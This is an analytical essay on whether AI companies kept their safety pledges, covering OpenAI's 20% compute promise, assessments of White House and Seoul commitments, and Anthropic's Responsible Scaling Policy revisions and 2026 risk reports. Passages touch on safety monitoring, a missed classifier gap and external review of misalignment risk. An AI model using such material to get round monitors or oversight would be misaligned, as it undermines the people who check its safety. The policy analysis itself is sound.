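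Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI reviewed the team's regular compute budget every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

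A later estimate comes from a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. A share of 1% or 2% is roughly what the back-loaded reading of the 20% promise allows in an early year, though it looks like a plain breach to most people who remember the promise.

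### Which teams the promise covered

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their paraphrase of the pledge left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound much larger. It also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the promise easier to keep because far more of OpenAI's work would count.

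In a reply that NDTV attributes to its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI described a commitment of at least 20% of the resources "we had secured" over a "multi-year period", and said this was always meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. OpenAI said it was still upholding the commitment but gave no figure for what it had spent, though the senators had asked for a percentage if it did not plan to honour the pledge. At about the same time, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Engadget that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company, but he gave no baseline or end date.

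OpenAI was partly right about the original wording. In its announcement, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so it had not clearly promised the whole 20% to one team. However, the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse and bias, so compute spent on making ChatGPT safer would not naturally count towards the pledge. It would count under the later description, which changed the scope in OpenAI's favour by extending the pledge to safety efforts in general.

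Constantin reported that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. The match with the pledge's 20% is a coincidence, since the pledge was a share of 2023 compute for research on future models and the system monitors current ones. But if the fleet had grown to 10C and the system covered a tenth of it, monitoring would use 0.2C in a year. On the company-wide reading, OpenAI could count that as the entire four-year pledge without doing any new alignment research.

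The simplicity of the promise did help people hold OpenAI to account, because journalists and senators remembered "20%" and kept asking about it. They might not have done that with a page of accounting terms. But they had no way to prove a breach. A better version would have kept the short headline and added the size of C in chip-hours, a minimum for each quarter, the kinds of research that count, and an auditor to publish the total.

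OpenAI might not have agreed to a version with quarterly amounts. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so it was useful to the company whether or not the compute arrived. The magazine reported that when Leike complained about the shortage of compute, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Setting quarterly amounts in July 2023 would probably have made that clear before researchers joined or stayed because of the promise.

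## What outside assessments found about kept promises

Unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge, many AI promises leave public evidence, such as model reports, bug bounty pages and safety frameworks. Several groups have used this evidence to score companies. An assessor first has to turn each promise into tests that a company can pass or fail, and the choice of tests affects the scores considerably.

### Turning a promise into yes-or-no tests

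The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 promised to:

1. test their models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
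7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The text ran to three pages. The White House did not specify what would count as keeping a commitment, and it gave nobody the job of checking.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers: the original seven, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned each of 30 excerpts from the eight commitments into a test, which they call an indicator. In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company passed if it named such a team and published evidence that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.

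Researchers judged 16 companies on 30 tests each, making 480 decisions in total. Two researchers made each decision separately, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company failed a test if it had published too little evidence, even if it was doing what it had promised.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Ambiguous wording was a main source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies published. Companies passed about half the tests, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time, and 75.6% is only about halfway between that and perfect agreement. The Australian nursing-home raters, who could inspect the homes in person, agreed more often.

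The researchers also refined their criteria while scoring, so no company could have known in 2023 exactly what it would have to show. OpenAI failed the test on trust and safety teams because it had published nothing about a team of that name, although it had set up a Safety and Security Committee.

### The scores, and two figures for the same promise

The average company passed 53.3% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 (83.3%), and Apple did worst with four (13.3%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

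The paper gives two averages for the promise to protect model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The scorers applied three tests to each of 16 companies and recorded 11 passes in 48 decisions, or 22.9%. Palantir received three of those passes automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as failing all three tests leaves eight passes, or 17%. It seems fairer to leave Palantir out, which gives eight passes in 45 decisions, or 18%.

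Automatic passes matter more for the promise to mark AI-generated content, on which companies averaged 92%. Half the companies made no audio or image models and passed by default. The other half averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Without any automatic passes, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%.

### Did companies keep the precise promises better?

The table compares some of the 30 tests. The pass counts come from Wang and colleagues, while the three columns before them are rough judgments. The row on access to weights leaves out Palantir.

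| Promise | Wording | Promised to publish? | Commercial interest | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | Fairly precise | Yes | Helps to sell the model | 16 of 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | Fairly precise | Yes | May put customers off | 5 of 16 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | Fairly precise | Yes | May put customers off | 5 of 16 |
| Offer a bug bounty that covers AI | Precise | No | Finds flaws, but may embarrass | 8 of 16 |
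| Limit access to weights to staff who need it | Precise | No | Protects trade secrets | 3 of 15 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | No | Good publicity | 12 of 16 |
| Protect children | Vague | No | Good publicity | 11 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | No | Costs money, may slow releases | 2 of 16 |

Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. The companies made a concrete promise either to set up a bounty, contest or prize for their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing bounty program. Eight of the 16 companies had done at least one, so half of them kept the promise as written. The average score was only 34%, which is a little low because the researchers scored the two options as separate tests and gave half marks to a company that chose one.

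Even 50% is lower than the 55% average for the seventh commitment, which was probably the vaguest of the eight. So companies did not keep precise promises better, at least on these scores. But companies could pass more easily on vague promises, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta passed on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company without a bug bounty could not pass so easily. The precise wording lowered the score by making failures easier to see.

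The scorers judged some vague promises more strictly than others. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact". Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI failed because descriptions of the fund mentioned only capabilities.

The three reporting promises in the table make a better comparison, because all three come from the sixth commitment and the companies had promised to publish all of this information. Every company reported what its models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Commercial interest probably explains much of the gap, since listing a model's capabilities helps to sell it. Effort may explain some of it, because developers measure capabilities anyway, while testing whether a model can help to make a weapon takes extra work. The standard for safety reporting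 was also stricter. Nvidia published safety results but failed because none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Secrecy better explains the low scores on model weights. Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights from theft, and their promise to do so didn't require them to describe how. A company may therefore have kept the promise fully and still scored zero. Anthropic failed the test on limiting access because its policy discussed access controls without specifying that they covered weights.

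Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and let the public verify them. They think a precise commitment can still be easy to read, because drafters can put the details in an appendix. The short main text could then attract support, while the appendix would define what counts as a breach.

It is harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership alone was enough to pass two of the 30 tests, but that accounts for at most 7 points of the 34-point gap. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments before they signed, in which case much of the difference would have existed without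 any pledge.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit is a cleaner test. When the summit opened on 10 February 2025, the 16 original signers stood as follows:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI.
- **Published a draft:** xAI.
- **Published something related:** IBM and Samsung. METR lists Samsung separately from the companies with frameworks, as it does IBM, since Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.
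- **Published nothing:** Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Nine of the 16 companies (56%) met the deadline, barely above the average for the White House commitments, even though publishing a document takes little effort. However, the companies that missed it were less important than those that met it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all met it, and xAI at least had a draft.

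The deadline also seems to have changed behavior. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon had almost nine months to publish, but all did so between 3 and 10 February. At least some of them were very likely responding to the date. This is better evidence that a promise had an effect than anything in the White House scores.

In its draft, xAI also promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May, and published the final version on 20 August. Everyone could see the breach and nobody could reasonably dispute it, but xAI faced almost no penalty, so the first two factors in the enforcement formula were close to one and the third was close to zero.

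The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, launched a tracker that graded the signers on the whole Seoul pledge as well as the deadline. The group found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component. One of the ten was Meta, which had published a framework a week before the summit. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also criticised every company's risk thresholds, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, as vague and incomplete.

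Requiring every component is a strict standard. If a company had a 90% chance of satisfying each of the pledge's eight paragraphs, independently of the others, it would satisfy all eight only 43% of the time. The finding that ten of 16 companies fell short is therefore compatible with most companies having done most of what they promised.

Of the original 16 companies, only xAI has since published a final framework, raising the count from nine to ten. Four more companies joined the pledge after the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, have published frameworks. In total, 12 of the 20 companies have done so.

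The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest check, covering nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed the Seoul pledge, and two of those, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that only regulators can read, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish.

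### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google met the Seoul deadline, but critics accused it of breaking its promises the following month. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a report on a model's abilities, limits and test results. In 2023 Google had promised the White House to publish such reports for all significant new public releases. At Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments and whether outsiders were involved.

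Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller version later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through safety checks.

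The critics seem right that Google failed to serve the purpose of the promise. Members of the public could use the model within days, whatever Google called it, and they did so without the information that a model card is supposed to give them. A breach of the wording is harder to show because neither text defined a release or set a date for the report, so Google could argue that publishing it 22 days later was not late. Requiring the report "on or before the day that anyone outside the company can use the model" would have settled the matter.

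The dispute also shows a weakness of periodic scoring. An assessor who checked Google's website at the end of 2025 would have found a model card and recorded a pass, despite the three weeks without one.

### How good are the published frameworks?

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a poor framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed the content of the 12 published frameworks. They scored each on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

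Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. An imaginary company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
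| Analysis: setting and measuring limits | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is useful because companies often argue that stricter promises would be impractical, which is hard to argue when a rival has already made them. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy existing practice from other industries. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

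However, the ceiling probably exaggerates what one company could easily do. If one company scored 80% on security and 10% on testing, and a rival scored the reverse, each would average 45%. The ceiling would be 80%, but a company would have to pay for both to reach it. Choosing the top score also favors scoring errors in a company's favor. If 12 companies deserved the same score on a criterion, and the scorers' errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

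Much of the weakness in the frameworks comes from the discretion they leave to companies. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Many promised to develop safeguards later, so nobody could judge in advance whether they would be adequate. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards without any company breaking its own rules.

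Some companies had also made their commitments weaker or less specific when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. Outsiders had trouble telling whether a company had learned something or had just found the old promise inconvenient.

These scores are not the share of promises that companies kept. Nobody at Seoul promised to manage AI like a nuclear power station, so a framework can score 18% and still satisfy the pledge. Nor do the scores measure conduct, because the researchers assessed what companies had written, not what they did. Three separate questions are easy to confuse here:

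| Question | Where the evidence is | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish a framework? | Its website | Ten of the 16 original Seoul signers did |
| Is the framework specific and thorough? | The text | Mostly not: the median score is 18% |
| Does the company obey it? | Mostly internal records | Largely unknown |

Cohere published its framework on time but got the lowest score for quality. The Future of Life Institute's index rates Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating comes from its own answer to a survey.

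The second and third questions also conflict. A company whose framework only requires it to "consider" a pause can comply fully by discussing one at a meeting, while a company that promises to stop at a measurable threshold may later break that promise publicly. Scoring companies only on compliance would therefore reward vague promises, and scoring them only on the text would reward them for promises they don't intend to keep.

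### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index tries to cover both what companies write and what they do. Institute staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and a panel of seven outside experts grades each company in each area. The panellists decide how much weight to give each indicator. The index averages their grades in each area and then averages the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

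| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades are less reliable than the numerical scores. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the index gives it a C in the tables but a C+ in the text. The ranking also covers many factors that have little to do with promises, such as chatbots' involvement in users' suicides and the companies' work for armed forces.

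The panel said even the better frameworks had "weak teeth", because they often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule its internal safety advisers. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks even though neither had published one, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. Mistral, which also had no framework, got an F. The grade measures safety management more broadly than its name suggests, so it cannot replace a count of which companies published a framework.

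### Objections to the scores

Companies control most of the evidence, so assessments can err in either direction. Wang and colleagues counted a promise as unkept if the company had disclosed nothing about it, which is unfair to a company that keeps its promises without publicizing it. They argue that the pledges were public and companies could easily publish more. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful, so a company that exaggerates may get a higher grade than one that is careful about what it claims.

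The choice of weights can also change the order. On the White House commitments, Google ranks third and Microsoft fourth if all 30 tests count equally. If the eight commitments count equally instead, Microsoft moves ahead of Google, and the average score falls from 53% to 49%. OpenAI ranks first and Apple last either way, so the broad ranking is probably sound, but a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

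A company might fairly complain that some assessors score it on their own priorities. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's index are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's Superintelligence Statement. No company had promised to do either. Members of the outside panel can give those indicators little weight, which offers companies some protection.

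The assessments are also less independent than they look. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its own panel does the grading. When both rank Anthropic first, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate assessments would be.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the 2026 index, but it had failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new member had joined the panel. The fall probably reflects worse conduct, since the panel criticised xAI for sexualised images of children and for lacking a real safety team, but the change in rank does not measure how much worse its conduct became.

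Scores can still be useful if they give other people something to act on. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that ranks internet and telecoms companies on users' rights. The research drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Such an index could raise both the chance that people notice a breach and the size of the embarrassment, which are two factors in the enforcement formula. But companies may also learn to write their frameworks to score well. A developer could gain several points from SaferAI by adding a risk officer and an audit clause to its framework, yet give neither the officer nor the auditor any power.

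Scoring companies on their promises works worst when they change the promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. If a company deleted its promise to pause, an assessor who compared its conduct only with the current text would find no violation when it did not pause.

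## How companies rewrite their own precise rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company withdrawing a promise to pause. Anthropic has issued nine versions of this safety framework since 2023 and keeps a public log of the changes, so anyone can see what the promise was, when the company dropped it and what replaced it.

### The original promise

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a framework. It grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If a model reached the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, quotes the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic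 harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable.

The table shows how the last version before the rewrite paired triggers with duties, and what happened to each pair.

| Trigger | Duty in version 2.2 (May 2025) | Duty in version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep safeguards at least that strong, whatever rivals do |
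| A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A written case that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level | None, because Anthropic removed this trigger |
| A model could dramatically accelerate AI progress | Safeguards beyond ASL-3, mostly undefined, but widely taken to include protecting model weights from theft by states | Work towards published goals. Protection against states is only a recommendation to the whole industry |

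Anthropic always had some discretion over the pause. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it decided what was acceptable.

Anthropic also made its exception for rivals' conduct much wider. Under version 1.0, it could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, but the exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it or thought it unimportant.

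### Smaller revisions before 2026

Anthropic had already loosened some of its most exact rules. When it introduced version 2.0 of the policy, it reviewed its first year and listed several requirements it had missed. Anthropic (2026) still records on its policy page that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit. The tests in one domain were also not designed to show the required safety margin, which was that a sixfold scale-up of a model would not reach a threshold.

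Exact numbers made both failures obvious, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them. It responded by extending the interval to six months and dropping the sixfold margin, arguing that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a company can usually find a plausible reason to relax a precise rule that is inconvenient.

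Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a single footnote. Anthropic had promised that ASL-3 security would protect model weights from most thieves. Among insiders, it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risks in question, but it narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet it.

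### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the general promise to pause, the trigger tied to automating an entry-level researcher's work, and the sequence of future safety levels. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the duty to delay in two situations, which an appendix describes. Both concern "highly capable" models, which then meant models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

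- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that strong argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

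Neither duty applies if Anthropic is ahead but a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition makes a pause hardest. The conditional duties cover the cases in which Anthropic would lose least by delaying, and even then the company decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

To make up for the lost promise, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with target dates. It calls these public goals, not "hard commitments". It also added a Risk Report, due every three to six months, that covers all released models and the riskier internal ones. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If the company argues partly that other developers would create similar risks anyway, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in a decision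 to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

The third addition is outside review of the Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they get a copy with almost nothing removed. But a review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether that is so.

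### The defence

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0 was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

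Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its public case. Some of the safeguards at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

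Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop if-then commitments and led the work on version 3.0, made the longest case for the change. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to one of its founders, so he was defending an employer in which his family had a large stake. His most original argument is that a policy can make the risk assessments it depends on less honest. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop for years, its staff will be under pressure to conclude that it has not.

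Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, and wrongly denying that it had crossed a threshold would cost $20 billion if an accepted judge found that it had. If the threshold is so ambiguous that the chance of such a finding is 10%, denial has an expected cost of $2 billion, so a company that cared only about money would deny crossing the threshold rather than pause.

Anthropic made it cheaper to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. In the example, the company would be willing to declare this if doing so cost less than $2 billion. The alternative is to raise the chance of an adverse finding above 25%, perhaps by letting an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to change something, but it does not show that Anthropic should have removed the pause.

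Karnofsky also argued that rules work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The requirement to stop people from tricking models into helping with biological weapons was both. It took many teams working together, and it led Anthropic to build much better filters. Protecting model weights from hostile states within two years was not achievable without something close to a pause, so that target distorted planning and did little to motivate anyone.

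The defence's last argument is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic accounts for one percentage point of a 4% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, that point disappears, but rivals may hire its staff, win its customers and feel less pressure to be careful. The pause reduces total risk only if these effects add less than one point to the risk from everyone else. Karnofsky expected that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money. He thought a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubted that anyone could specify them in advance.

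### The critics

Critics mostly objected that people had relied on the promise. One who had followed the policy closely recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he had never considered a voluntary pause a main aim of such policies. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

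The evidence about private conversations is mostly recollections, so it's hard to know how many employees said this or how firmly. The public wording is easier to judge. A reader could reasonably have thought the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards was firm, despite the footnote.

A related objection is that a promise does little to restrain a company that drops it when keeping it becomes burdensome. On this view, a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they could rewrite the policy if they did not. Karnofsky answered that revising the policy had been hard. He had started pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year.

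The objection is largely right about the commitment to pause, which Anthropic withdrew before it had to act on it. It goes too far if it means the whole policy was empty, because Anthropic built and activated the ASL-3 safeguards, apparently sooner and more thoroughly than it would have without the policy. The policy seems to have worked where compliance was burdensome but feasible.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought honesty about what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and they wanted some firm commitments in exchange, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals.

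### How much of this was about precision?

Only the complaint about ambiguous thresholds is about precision, and better drafting would not have solved it because Anthropic lacked a good way to measure danger. The company could have replaced its description of what a model could help someone do with "a score above 80% on this biology test". The trigger would then have been clear, but a model might pass the test without being dangerous.

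The arguments about hostile states and careless rivals are about acting alone. An exact promise can depend on what others do, so Anthropic could have stated prominently in 2023 that it would pause only if its main competitors did too. That promise would have been less inspiring, but fewer people would have felt misled.

The complaint that outsiders can't rely on a company's commitments is about the company's power to amend them. If Anthropic had promised to stop training at a named test score on a named date, its board could have deleted that promise on 24 February just as easily. Karnofsky hoped that people would judge each revision on its merits and not assume that loosening a commitment was bad. But people want a promise mainly for times when the party that made it later thinks breaking it would be better. If a company reconsiders its promises whenever it changes its mind, others learn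 little from them beyond its current plans.

### How the new arrangement worked in 2026

Anthropic issued four more versions by July. In April it clarified that it could pause even where the policy didn't require a pause, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

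Anthropic also kept redefining the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly account for much of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

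The August Risk Report was the first big test of this threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it ran to 186 pages and disclosed that a classifier, one of the filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. The safeguards against chemical and biological weapons were among the few things Anthropic had promised to maintain whatever its rivals did. The new reports therefore brought an embarrassing lapse to light, although the company had to find it first.

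The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, but the company thought it plausible that the overall speed-up was greater.

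The evaluator METR saw both. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

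In Anthropic's own illustration, ordinary progress amounts to a ninefold scale-up each year. Speeding that up by a factor of 2 would mean an 81-fold scale-up, while a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold. No one can measure AI progress that finely, so the threshold looks more exact than it is, and whoever makes the judgment calls decides the outcome.

On the same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to AP's summary (2026), METR found that development was running around twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers could read METR's conclusion but could not check most of its reasons.

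Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, since one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

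Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof instead of acting on expectations may act too late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to examine than test results.

Karnofsky predicted that companies would be more candid if candour had milder consequences for them, and the November announcement fits that. Under the nearest equivalent threshold in version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to find much stronger security, pause, invoke its exception or amend the policy. Version 3.4 required it to continue with security research, logging, alignment tests and reports, much of which it had already planned. But Anthropic made the announcement in a filing to investors, and it could be sued for misleading them. An outside evaluator had also just pointed out how close the numbers were. Either of these may have mattered more than the milder requirements.

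The announcement also exposed a gap in the wording on outside review. Anthropic must get a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through expected progress, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that no review is required yet.

Anthropic has been inviting reviews before it had to. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and in May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The terms of the reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any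 part of it, though it did neither. The Trust had not used its new power to request a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

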